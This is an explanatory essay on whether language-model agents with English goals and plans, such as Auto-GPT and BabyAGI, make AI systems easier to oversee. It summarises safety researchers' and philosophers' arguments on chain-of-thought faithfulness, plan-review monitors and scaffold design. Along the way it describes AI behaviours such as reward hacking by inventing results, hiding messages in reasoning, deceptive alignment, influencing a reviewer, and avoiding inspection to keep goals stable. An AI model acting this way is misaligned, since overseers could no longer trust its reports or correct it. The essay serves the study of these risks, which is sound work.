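# Were language-model agents that reason in English a more transparent path to AGI?

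## What a language-model agent was in 2023, and what it was compared with

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on the text it returns. The first ones to reach a wide public, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, appeared in spring 2023. Both kept their goals, plans and memories in ordinary English. This encouraged several researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. They thought that if developers reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) by improving such agents, people could read the agents' plans and correct them. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, would then be easier than for agents that learn how to act through training. Critics replied that the English might not be the real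 reasoning, that much of the computation happens inside the model where people can't read it, and that developers would soon turn to training agents anyway.

This debate mixes two claims. The first is that an agent is easier to oversee if ordinary program code holds its goals and plans as text. The second is that the words a model writes before it answers or acts show how it reached that answer or action. Either claim can hold without the other. A chatbot may write out its reasoning at length with no surrounding program to store its plans, and a program may store a list of goals while the model returns commands without reasons.

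### The model and its written reasoning

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every token that could follow, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). This computation is called a forward pass. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a hundred-token paragraph takes a hundred passes. Each pass consists of many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers and leaves no readable record of its working.

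A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it gives an answer or acts. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may answer 408 straight away, or it may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The 340 and the 68 then become part of the input to every later pass through the network, which can use them much as a person uses figures on scrap paper. Weng's overview *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (2023) described the instruction to "think step by step" as already standard. According to Weng, it makes the model use more computation on a hard task by splitting the task into easier ones, and it gives some insight into how the model gets its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a theoretical reason to expect the written reasoning to be useful. The design of these networks limits what they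 can compute internally, so a sufficiently complicated computation has to pass through written tokens. Multi-step reasoning that stays in the network's internal numbers is called latent reasoning.

### Inside the loop

By itself a language model only produces text. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, passes text between the calls and connects the model to tools such as a search engine. A scaffolded agent is one whose scaffold stores its goals, plans and memory as text. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, put Auto-GPT online on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had shared the prototype of BabyAGI two days earlier.

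BabyAGI is the simpler program, with 140 lines, 105 of them working code. Nakajima's *babyagi* describes it as an endless loop. The code takes the first task off a list and sends it to the model with the overall objective. It stores the model's answer, calls the model to generate new tasks that follow from that answer, and calls it again to put the list in order. The three "agents" named in the code are three different prompts (input texts) to a language model, and the rest of the code keeps track of tasks and results. In the version in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, the task list is an ordinary queue, and before each task the code finds the five stored entries most similar to the objective and gives the model the names of those past tasks. Nakajima's original did not carry out its own answers, according to Kahn; other developers soon wrote versions that acted on the internet.

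Auto-GPT had tools from the start. The user typed a name, a description and a few goals in English, and the code pasted them into a long fixed prompt that listed twenty permitted commands, including searching the web, writing a file, running a Python program and starting another agent. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (Tebbs, 2023) records a complete prompt from 18 April 2023, which ends with the date and time, a slot for memories under the words "This reminds you of these events from your past", and an instruction to choose the next command. On the first round there were no earlier actions to summarize, and in Maarten Grootendorst's walk-through the summary reads only "I was created".

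The model has to reply in a fixed format, with a "thoughts" block followed by a "command" block. The thoughts block has fields for the thought itself, the reasoning, a plan, a criticism and a summary to show the user. The command block has a name and arguments. The code extracts the command, runs it and puts the result into the next prompt. The standard text of the prompt includes a warning that its length is limited to about 4,000 words and an instruction to save important information to files. For longer storage, the agents of that spring used a vector database. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings, and later fetches the passages closest in meaning to what the agent is working on. The loop runs until the model issues the command that marks the task as finished or the user stops it.

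None of this worked very well. Weng found that the models made formatting errors so often that much of the demonstration code was for parsing their replies. She also found that they adjusted their plans poorly after unexpected errors.

The following log is invented, in the manner of Auto-GPT. The user wants a list of campsites.

| Stage | Readable text | Work done by program code | Present only in the network |
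|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find three quiet campsites within two hours of Leeds. Save names and prices to a file." | Pastes the goal into the standard prompt and calls the model | What counts as "quiet" |
| Subtasks | Reasoning: "Small sites tend to be quieter." Plan: search, compare, save. Command: search for small campsites near Leeds | Checks the format, extracts the command, runs the search | Why small size came to stand for quiet; which other plans were close contenders |
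| Tool result | "Moor View, £18, adults only. Beck Farm, £22, live music on Saturdays." | Fetches the web page, has a model summarise it, adds the summary to the next prompt | Which details of the page to drop |
| Memory | The same two sentences, in storage | Files them with their lists of numbers; fetches the closest matches later | Which passages count as similar |
| Next step | Reasoning: "Beck Farm has live music, so it is not quiet. I need two more sites." Command: search again | Runs the search and begins another round | What tipped the choice against Beck Farm |

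A programmer can check the code column line by line, and reading the text column takes no expertise. But every stage also has an entry in the last column, including the stage where the agent gives its reason for rejecting Beck Farm. The scaffold needs only the command in order to act, and the reply format does not ensure that the command follows from the reasoning above it.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

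The technology site Digital Trends wrote that Auto-GPT's printed thoughts were "telling you exactly what the AI is doing and why". The "what" is mostly fair, since the code runs the command shown in the log. The "why" assumes more, because the printed thoughts may not be the reasons the model chose that command. The phrase also doesn't distinguish between at least three meanings of "transparent".

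The weakest is legibility: a person can read the text and understand it. The sentence about live music passes easily.

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. If the network had ruled out Beck Farm because of its price, and cited the live music only because it made a plausible sentence, the log would look the same. An investigator could test this by deleting the music from the stored summary and running the step again. If the network still rules out Beck Farm, the music did not decide the choice.

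Faithful text can still be incomplete if it leaves out something that matters. The agent may have rejected Beck Farm because of the music, but the network may also have passed over every site that takes bookings only by telephone, and this appears nowhere in the log. A reader who checked each sentence would find nothing false but still not know how the agent chose.

For many purposes, an overseer doesn't need a complete account of the agent's reasoning. Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can predict or detect a behaviour of interest from the written reasoning. For example, an overseer who only wants to stop the agent from spending money needs the text to reliably show any intention to spend, and can ignore gaps elsewhere.

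A scaffold makes an agent legible with almost no extra work. It also provides a little of the causal link that faithfulness requires. Each call to the model starts afresh from the prompt, so anything the agent carries from one call to the next has to pass through stored text. If a user changes "Leeds" to "York" in the goal, the next call receives the changed text. The scaffold does not provide this link within a call, where the model writes its reasons and its command together.

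### The rival: an agent trained end to end

Safety researchers compared this design with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. End-to-end training does this on whole tasks, so the system learns how to plan and act instead of following steps fixed by a programmer.

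Ought (2022), a non-profit research lab, used the example of MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which reached expert level without human games or hard-coded rules. MuZero has three networks. The first turns an observation o into an internal state, s = h(o). The second predicts the state that follows an action a, s′ = g(s, a). The third estimates a state's value and gives probabilities for the next move. These parts could be labelled perception, a model of the world and judgement, but such labels describe the designers' plan and may not describe what the numbers inside the program mean. Training adjusts all three networks together to maximise reward and keep their outputs consistent, and nothing in that process requires s to correspond to anything on the board that a player could name.

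In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, defined language-model agents as systems whose parts each solve a task that people can understand and exchange information in a form that people can understand. He contrasted them with systems optimised end to end, for which he expected lessons about building language-model agents to be of marginal use.

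The difference is one of degree, since the language model inside Auto-GPT was itself trained. Ought conceded that neural networks always fall partly on the outcome side, because each layer does whatever makes the network as a whole succeed. The two designs differ in how much behaviour the training algorithm may shape as a single piece, which can be one reply or the entire job from goal to finished file. Developers can also train a language model on whole tasks while it continues to write a chain of thought, which keeps the written reasoning but removes the programmer's fixed steps. This mixed case became important when developers later turned to trained agents.

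Trained agents also differ in what they are rewarded for. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result was good. For the campsite agent, it might be 1 if the file holds three names with prices and 0 otherwise. Training would then reinforce every step of a successful run, including lucky and improper ones. A process reward depends on an overseer's judgement of each step, regardless of what the step actually leads to. The overseer scores "search for small campsites near Leeds" before anyone knows what the search will find. Ought illustrated the difference with a business adviser. Training the adviser on returns favours decisions that look good in hindsight, whereas supervising its process favours decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand.

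Outcome rewards encourage reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, an agent that fills the file with two invented campsites earns the same reward as one that finds two real ones. Process rewards reduce this incentive, because inventing a campsite earns nothing unless the overseer mistakes it for good work. But they reward only what the overseer recognises as good, so a sound step scores badly if it looks odd or is hard to explain.

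### Where the idea came from

The hope predates the agents. In 2023, Christiano traced his own version to a post from early 2015 and to ALBA, a training protocol he discussed in 2016, in which models trained on human feedback would solve harder problems by writing out a chain of thought and dividing up the task. His 2023 description uses vocabulary that spread after the work it describes, and he acknowledged that the 2015 post contained distracting simplifications. In 2021 David Shapiro published a book on what he called natural language cognitive architecture, a design for general AI with a language model at its centre. A similar term still in use, *language model cognitive architecture*, is listed on the forum LessWrong as another name for language-model agents, with the model as a "cognitive engine" and other components adding memory and direction towards a goal.

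In April 2022, Ought argued for process-based systems, which it defined as systems built on task decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. It compared them to engineering projects such as the James Webb Space Telescope, which astronomers trusted to unfold because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. Ought also acknowledged that when a system starts with a meaningful division of labour, developers can almost always raise its score on any single measure by training the whole system end to end, after which nobody can interpret the parts in isolation. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

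Tamera Lanham published "Externalized reasoning oversight" on 3 August 2022, almost eight months before Auto-GPT. Her proposal concerned a model that reads a question, writes out its steps and answers, without needing a loop, tools or stored goals. She asked researchers to find tests of whether the steps are authentic, build models that pass those tests, and then oversee the reasoning itself, blocking an output when the steps behind it are unacceptable. Ought meant to secure authenticity by dividing the work among separate calls that do not share the wider context, and by avoiding end-to-end optimisation across them. Lanham did not rule out such training. She considered rewarding models for reasoning that human judges approve of, but warned that this could teach a model to disguise its reasoning or hide messages in it.

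## The safety researchers' case for agents that think in English

Ought and Lanham had each described a system that developers would have to choose for the sake of safety. After Auto-GPT, hobbyists and start-ups were building agents that kept their plans in English simply because that was the easiest way to make an agent. Seth Herd, who had studied human thought with neural network models of the brain for about 23 years before turning to AI alignment, responded within a fortnight. His post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (April 2023) lists ten quick predictions, most of them alarming. He expected the internet to fill with such agents within a year, and some of them to be hostile. But he also suggested that important parts of alignment might be a lot easier than most researchers had thought, because the agents take their goals and think in English. He said this gives people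 "incredibly easy interpretability", where interpretability means being able to understand what the system is doing internally.

### Goals that a person can write and read

Herd was comparing these agents with systems that acquire their goals through training. Nobody can read such a system's goals by inspecting its network, and a developer who wants to change them has to retrain it and hope the change carries over to new situations. With Auto-GPT, the user can read the goal and rewrite it.

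In a longer post on 18 April, Herd argued that English also suits goals that are hard to define, such as corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. A network trained on examples of corrigible behaviour may learn something that merely coincides with corrigibility in those examples. A language model has already learned how people talk about control and permission in a vast range of situations, so a written instruction may generalise better. Herd thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, already weighed ethical goals against practical ones much as a well-informed person does.

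The other half of Herd's case concerned the "alignment tax", safety researchers' term for whatever a developer gives up, in money, time or performance, by choosing a safer design. Most of the promising proposals he knew of required a different way of training models, and he couldn't see who would pay for that. But an agent like Auto-GPT needs written goals to work at all. Getting it to book the right flight also raises many of the same problems as getting it to respect human life, because in both cases the agent has to understand the words, keep track of several goals and stay on task. Herd therefore argued that companies would fund much of the safety work by developing commercial agents. This part of the argument is about scaffolds, and it doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons being true.

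Herd did not assume that anyone understood the model itself. He borrowed an image then popular among researchers, of a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask. The network can produce the words of almost any character, and the mask is the character it is currently producing. In Herd's version, the mask speaks and uses the tools. The scaffold prompts the network, as often as necessary, to continue the words of a character who has the goals the user wrote. To do harm on purpose, the network would have to trick the whole system it is part of.

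Herd made this picture conditional on the network having no goals of its own. He also expected slips. A model that has learned from fiction may slide from a helpful character into a villain, because many fictional villains pretend to be good until late in the story. Researchers call this the Waluigi effect. Herd hoped that constant reminders would catch it. Even so, he thought that the agent's trains of thought would wander, and that it could run unattended only with clever error-catching loops.

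### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

Herd proposed one such loop in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (July 2023). Once the agent has a plan, the scaffold calls a fresh instance of the model with a prompt that contains the plan and the goals but none of the discussion that led to them. This instance describes how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. For each danger described, the scaffold prompts further instances, in several wordings, to estimate how likely that outcome is. Ordinary code averages the estimates, so answers of 2, 3, 5, 5 and 10 per cent become 5 per cent. If an outcome is severe and likely enough to pass a threshold, the code has the model revise the plan, or it stops and requests a person's input.

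Suppose the campsite agent planned to email the owners under a false name to find out how noisy their sites really are. An instance that had spent forty rounds looking for quiet sites might consider this a clever idea, but a fresh instance asked only for the plan's worst side effect would have no earlier work to defend.

Herd compared the agent to a committee whose members keep changing. Members with no memory of earlier meetings can't easily plot together, and drawing them from different companies' models would make it harder still. He thought the review would cost little because developers already want to check whether a plan will work, and similar calls can check whether it is safe. As evidence that extra calls can improve results enough to justify their cost, he cited Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold that has GPT-4 propose and discard several lines of reasoning. It raised the success rate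 on an arithmetic puzzle from 4% to 74%, and each branch is text that a reviewer can read. In *System 2 Alignment*, a later restatement, Herd still described such measures as almost free to develop and cheap to run.

The reviewer only blocks actions. If a developer also used its verdicts as rewards, training would favour plans that pass the review, whether or not they are safe. Herd claimed that the network faces "no direct optimization pressure" to deceive as long as developers do not train the agent further by reinforcement learning. He acknowledged an indirect pressure, since developers will want to loosen a review that wastes resources or vetoes too many plans. A planner might also influence the reviewer by describing its own plan as very safe and beneficial.

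Five reviewers that are instances of one network have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Using different models helps only to the extent that they fail in different ways. One commenter also doubted that the review would take little compute. He thought that a model relying on common sense would judge complicated social plans badly, and that a proper review would need whole textbooks in the prompt, loaded again for each topic. Herd accepted nearly all of this commenter's criticisms and agreed that people should not build AGI this way. But he expected developers to build AGI without waiting for a safer design, and he thought that the other designs they were likely to use had most of the same faults and lacked the readable text.

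### Smaller models, more steps

Christiano's July 2023 essay was mainly about how much ARC Evals, a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, should publish about what language-model agents could do. Some people in AI safety feared that publishing would speed up work on agents. Christiano answered that this would be less harmful than they thought, because agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful systems. He argued that, at a fixed level of capability, systems are safer the more developers rely on agents rather than larger models.

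Christiano was comparing two ways of reaching the same capability, which is why he specified "at a fixed level of capability." One uses a large model that does most of the work inside the network, and the other uses a weaker model that makes many calls and passes readable text between them. Adding a scaffold to a given model, by contrast, makes it more capable, which may make it more dangerous.

One of Christiano's reasons for preferring the weaker model was that an agent like Auto-GPT doesn't need a measurable target. At each step the model picks something that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so its knowledge of what people find acceptable affects every step. An agent that imitates a sensible person's next step has no incentive to invent campsites. He thought such agents could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

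Christiano was also worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal for the time being. He tied this risk to the complexity of the model that developers optimise end to end. A simpler model has less capacity for such a strategy, and if agents work well, developers can reach a given level of ability with simpler models. People, rather than an algorithm, would then design the interfaces between the agent's parts.

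A more general reason is that dividing a complicated task into parts people understand makes it easier to see what the whole system is doing and why. It also gives people more places to intervene. An overseer who sees the search, the summary and the comparison behind a list of campsites can correct the summary and let the rest continue, instead of only being able to accept or reject the finished list.

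Christiano's last and most ambitious reason was that he saw chain of thought and task decomposition as the most plausible way to get from systems weaker than people to trustworthy systems stronger than people. Suppose many calls to a model, M₀, divide up a problem and reason through it in writing. Together they form a slower system, A(M₀), that gives better answers than M₀ does alone. Developers then train a new model, M₁, to produce answers of that quality directly, a step researchers call distillation. A(M₁) should be better still, and developers can repeat the cycle.

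A commenter asked why developers should train at all in the second half of the cycle, when they could rely on written reasoning and decomposition alone. Christiano thought this would probably be too weak to compete with other systems. He found it more promising to train M₁ simply to imitate the answers of A(M₀), but expected imitation to hurt performance and produce odd artefacts. He preferred process reward, which ignores an action's consequences. An overseer would score the action, perhaps after reading a justification or listening to a debate between AI assistants. He considered this about as safe as imitation and guessed that it would cut the risk of the method being hopelessly uncompetitive by about 30%.

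The commenter reasonably replied that if the overseer discusses the action with a large group before scoring it, the discussion is itself a consequence of the action, and a model could learn to influence it. Christiano himself thought there was a good chance that process reward would still not be competitive, in which case developers would have to find new techniques or use outcomes with care. He also said he would quickly change his mind if process reward turned out to increase the risk of deceptive alignment at a given level of capability. Distillation also leaves less reasoning for people to read, because M₁ does inside the network some of what M₀ had to write out. The method's safety then depends heavily on the overseer's scores, and less on anyone reading M₁'s thoughts.

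Christiano also gave an argument for not holding agents back that doesn't depend on their being safer. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents will be left unmade, and they may all arrive at once when AI is already dangerous. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later, with plausible values from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that for technical safety work, a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now. On those estimates the gain equals the loss (0.5 × 2 = 1), and he thought that late days were worth even more for policy. This left him only tentatively in favour of faster progress on agents, and he strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as a safety strategy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that developers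 would more likely train agents end to end than build them from readable steps.

### Where the agency comes from

In December 2023 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who noted that he didn't work directly on language models, asked how a model that only continues text can produce an agent. The model may be imitating a person or character in its training data, which he considered mostly a side issue. Otherwise the agency comes from the scaffold or from fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a model's weights to improve it at a particular task.

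He worried that if developers fine-tune a model by keeping whatever version does best on a task, they may be selecting for agency, because the ability to pursue goals is useful for almost everything. Nobody writes down the goals such a model acquires, and by default nobody will understand them.

When the agency comes from a scaffold, people can read everything the agent puts into words while it plans, and they can rewrite its goals. Cotton-Barratt described this as transparency "by construction". This transparency doesn't extend to the process that produces each thought, but he suggested that the process may be much less agent-like than the whole system. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also based a case for safety on the architecture of such agents in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023).

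Cotton-Barratt expected real systems to combine scaffolding with fine-tuning, and he saw that this could undo the advantage in transparency. A model that has acquired its own top-level goals through fine-tuning may have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts in the text that the scaffold stores. An overseer could still read that text just as easily but would have less reason to believe it.

Cotton-Barratt's remedy was to avoid selecting for agency. Developers could fine-tune a model to give honest and helpful answers to small questions, but should not fine-tune it for success at large tasks in the world. For the campsite agent, this would allow rewards for accurate summaries of web pages, but not for completed holidays. He was similarly cautious about the scaffold. He accepted some automated testing of scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks, but testing a great many of them on one fixed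 task seemed dangerous to him, because the winner might pursue that task in ways that don't show in its messages.

He took seriously the objection that developers who optimise everything at once will beat those who hold back. He conceded that a purely optimised agent would be unlikely to have readable internals, but he thought developers could also use large amounts of computing power to search among readable scaffolds, and that people might accept some loss of efficiency in exchange for transparency.

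### A stricter standard

The company Conjecture had proposed a more demanding design a month before Auto-GPT appeared. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The aim was to reproduce the logic of human reasoning without copying the brain's neurons. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. It wanted engineers to use as little Magic as possible and to record where and why they used it. It compared these records to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code "unsafe" if it escapes the usual memory checks.

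The finished system would have to meet five requirements:

- Its building blocks are ones that engineers can understand and implement.
- It contains so little Magic that engineers can put limits on its abilities and on the consequences of using it.
- Its behaviour and abilities do not suddenly change.
- It stays within roughly human abilities, and when it fails, it fails in ways that people recognise.
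- A careful user can direct it to many useful tasks without it becoming dangerous.

Conjecture added the test that these systems should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without much changing how it behaves.

Auto-GPT would fail most of this. Its code is simple, but each step depends on a call to a large general-purpose model whose abilities nobody had fully mapped. Labelling each call "Magic" would be accurate but would not help much. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* lists agents built on language models as part of the "risky 'default' path". It proposes instead to build AI component by component, making sparing use of language models trained for specific, predictable tasks.

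This shows how much Herd and Christiano were willing to leave unexplained to get a design that people were already building. Conjecture admitted that its route to AGI would be slower, and compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that needed a lot of specialised human work and still played far worse than the later AlphaZero, which learned by training. Conjecture also withheld most technical details to avoid helping competitors. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* objects that outsiders would have to take the system's safety on trust, as they do with existing models, and that rivals could copy the new architecture without its precautions.

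### What the authors conceded

None of these researchers thought that readable text guaranteed transparency. Herd noted in April 2023 that nobody knew how much processing a model does to produce each piece of text, and that the text could become deceptively different from that processing. Training on human ratings might also encourage steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. By July he was discussing evidence that models sometimes give the same final answer after someone changes the intermediate steps. He hoped to reduce the problem by giving each model call a smaller piece of the task. Christiano expected written reasoning on questions of a given difficulty to become less faithful as models improved, because stronger models can answer them without it.

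The transcripts would also be very long. Herd guessed that an agent approaching human ability would produce from hundreds to millions of prompts and responses for one useful plan. At ten seconds each, a million exchanges would take one person about 2,800 hours to read. Herd and Cotton-Barratt both wanted AI systems to do most of this reading, so people would also have to trust those systems.

Goals could drift as well. Herd warned that an agent might misinterpret its starting goals or lose them among its subgoals, and that its behaviour would change over time if it kept learning. He suggested adding a goal of keeping the other goals stable, but noted in a footnote that this would give the agent a reason to avoid inspection, since a person who reads its thoughts may decide to change its goals.

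Readable goals don't help when the person who writes them wants to do harm. Somebody had already given a copy of Auto-GPT, called ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It was not capable enough to get far, but anyone could read its plans, and Herd thought they might at least frighten the public into taking the danger seriously. He expected capable agents to become available to everyone, though, and concluded that preventing hostile ones would ultimately require very strong global monitoring, including an end to all encryption. Conjecture did not claim to have an answer to malicious users either.

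Herd later reviewed his April predictions and found that agents had improved more slowly than he expected, partly because written reasoning had not worked as well by default as he had hoped. People rarely write down all their steps, so models had not learned the skill from ordinary text, and improving it took specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1. He now thought the biggest advantage of these agents was that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended, so his case relied less on people being able to read the agents' reasoning.

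### What the case assumes

The authors relied on different parts of the following list, and Conjecture rejected some of it, but the full case for language-model agents as a safer path to AGI needs all of these assumptions:

1. Developers continue to build agents from steps that people can read, even when training the whole system would make it perform better.
2. The written reasoning is faithful.
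3. A single call to the model does too little hidden thinking to form and carry out a dangerous plan that never appears in the text.
4. Training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning or to pursue goals of its own. Herd's version requires no further reinforcement learning of the agent, and Christiano's allows it with process reward.
5. The goal in the prompt is the one that the agent pursues, in the sense that its author intended, and it continues to do so over a long task.
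6. Somebody, or some other AI system, reads enough of the text to notice a bad plan, does not share the planner's blind spots, and can stop the agent in time.
7. The people who run the most capable agents want them to be safe.

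## The philosophers' argument from written beliefs and desires

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (*AI & Society*, August 2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate that AGI, if people develop it, has about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They argue that the arrival of agents like Auto-GPT should cut that risk roughly tenfold. The figure covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AGI, not those that somebody causes on purpose.

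The philosophers start from the premise that the chance of losing control of AGI depends on how hard it is to align. They claim that agents with goals and plans in English avoid or reduce three known problems that make alignment hard. They also claim that an AGI could be such an agent and that developers will probably build it that way. The journal version defends the first of these two claims about AGI at some length. Many people see language models that handle images as well as text as a promising path to AGI, and a language agent is one of these models with a scaffold added. It would still need suitable tools, enough memory for long plans and a model that reasons well enough to revise them, but the philosophers see no obstacle in principle.

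### What makes a sentence a belief

Philosophers use "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents fit this pattern because of how their programs use stored sentences.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a language agent and, according to *Scaffolded LLMs*, ran on its own instance of GPT-3.5. A resident starts with a written backstory that gives an occupation, relationships and goals. The program describes the resident's surroundings in words, and the model replies in words with what the resident does.

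The program records everything a resident observes in a "memory stream", a growing list of English sentences. The list soon becomes too long to use whole, so the program has the model score the memories for importance and pick out those relevant to the current situation. It also periodically prompts the model for general conclusions about the resident's values and relationships, a step Park and colleagues call reflection, and adds these to the list. Each day the model writes a plan based on important memories from the day before. The program adds the plan to the list, and it guides the resident until events lead the model to revise it. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

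In this design, the code determines how the model uses each sentence. If the program stores "Sam Moore is the mayor" among a resident's observations, the model will plan around it as a fact, but if the program stores it among the resident's goals, the model will plan to bring it about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore describe the sentences as playing the roles of belief, desire and plan. In the version they first posted online, they wrote that language agents "have desires and beliefs", but in the journal version they claim only that the agents function as though they do, which is enough for the argument.

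One forum reader objected that English words in a file do not always mean what they appear to mean. Someone could alter BabyAGI so that it stores the opposite of each task and reverses it on retrieval. The list would then contain "Do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one. The authors replied that anyone who knows the program can translate the stored text back, and that this is enough to interpret the agent.

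The reply works for the altered BabyAGI because a programmer can read the line of code that does the reversing. It works less well for an ordinary agent. The code ensures that the goal reaches the model, but the network determines what difference the goal makes, and nobody can learn that by reading the code. For example, the network determined what counted as "quiet" for the campsite agent.

### Three problems with trained agents

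The first problem is reward misspecification, a mistake in the reward that allows reward hacking. Researchers tried to train a simulated robot to stack red Lego blocks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, because a stacked block sits higher than one on the table. The robot learned to flip the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking anything. An agent in a boat-racing game received points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

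A person can give a language agent a task in English, such as "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", without having to turn it into a formula. The model then generates a plan. A model such as GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a block from turning it upside down.

The second problem, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward is right. An agent may do well in training by pursuing a goal that only happens to coincide with the intended one, and then keep pursuing it when circumstances change. In one experiment, researchers trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys, where collecting every key was a good policy. When moved to an environment with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. They had learned to treat a means as an end. Safety researchers worry that an agent might make the same mistake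 about power, which is a means to almost any end, and seek it for its own sake.

A related failure occurs when two features always appear together in training. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether its goal was the colour or the shape. When it had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a language agent would rarely fail in these ways. Its user can state whether colour or shape matters, and a model that understands what keys are for will plan to collect only as many as it needs. When a reader tried the chest problem on GPT-4, it described taking only two keys after he clarified that any key opens any chest and that each works once. This mildly supports their view, though describing a sensible plan is easier than following one for hours. The clarification also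 shows that the written goal did not fully specify the task.

The paper itself contains evidence that these problems persist. It notes that language models trained on human ratings tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which is a case of misspecified reward. It also reports that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without being caught. The paper treats this as goal misgeneralisation, because the model seemed to have learned to be helpful whether or not the request was harmful. Both failures occur in the kind of model that a language agent uses to read its goals. A written goal saves the developer from designing a reward for each new task, but it does not undo what the model learned from earlier rewards.

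### Readable plans from an unreadable network

The third problem is uninterpretability. Few of a network's weights correspond to anything a person could name, and one artificial neuron may respond to both dogs and cars. The philosophers compare this with how societies control dangerous behaviour among people, where courts detect discrimination in hiring and misuse of force by police partly by asking those involved what they did and why. They contrast language agents with Gato, a DeepMind system that handles text, images and games with a single network and has no stored goals or plans to consult.

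The philosophers make two claims about language agents. The first, about scaffolds, is that these agents are interpretable because a person can read their goals and plans in the files. The second, about written reasoning, is that they are "explainable" because they act for reasons that people can understand. The philosophers support the second claim by predicting that if someone asked GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers would reliably match the changes it would make to the plan under different circumstances. Checking this would be a good test of faithfulness, but they report no experiment that does so. They did try, and fail, to reproduce in GPT-4 one published case of misleading reasoning by older models.

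The philosophers grant that the network inside the agent remains opaque, and they use a distinction between personal and subpersonal processes to explain why this need not matter. A person's beliefs, desires and plans are at the personal level, while the brain processes that make them possible are at the subpersonal level. We can understand that a colleague left early to catch a train without tracing her neurons. In the same way, the philosophers argue, people can explain what a language agent does by its stored plan, even though the calculations that produced the plan are unreadable. They say this lets researchers "skirt" the problem of working out what a network's internal parts do.

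The comparison with people is helpful but incomplete. People sometimes give false reasons, but others have learned from long experience when to be suspicious, and they share a similar brain and many of the same motives. Overseers have no such experience with a new network, and a model trained on human writing could sound like a person while arriving at its plans in some other way. So overseers can safely rely on the personal level only if the subpersonal processes do not regularly produce plans whose stated purpose differs from their effect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need a separate argument for that, which they offer when they discuss models with goals of their own.

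### The calculation

The 10% comes from estimates the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use his estimates for the last four propositions, each conditional on AGI and on the propositions before it. They think language agents lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately", and do not change the fourth. "Very substantially" and "moderately" mean reductions of 90% and 50% on the strong reading, and 50% and 25% on the modest reading.

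| Proposition | Carlsmith | Strong reading | Modest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder than building AGI that performs similarly but lacks this safeguard | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2. Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| 3. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
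| 4. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

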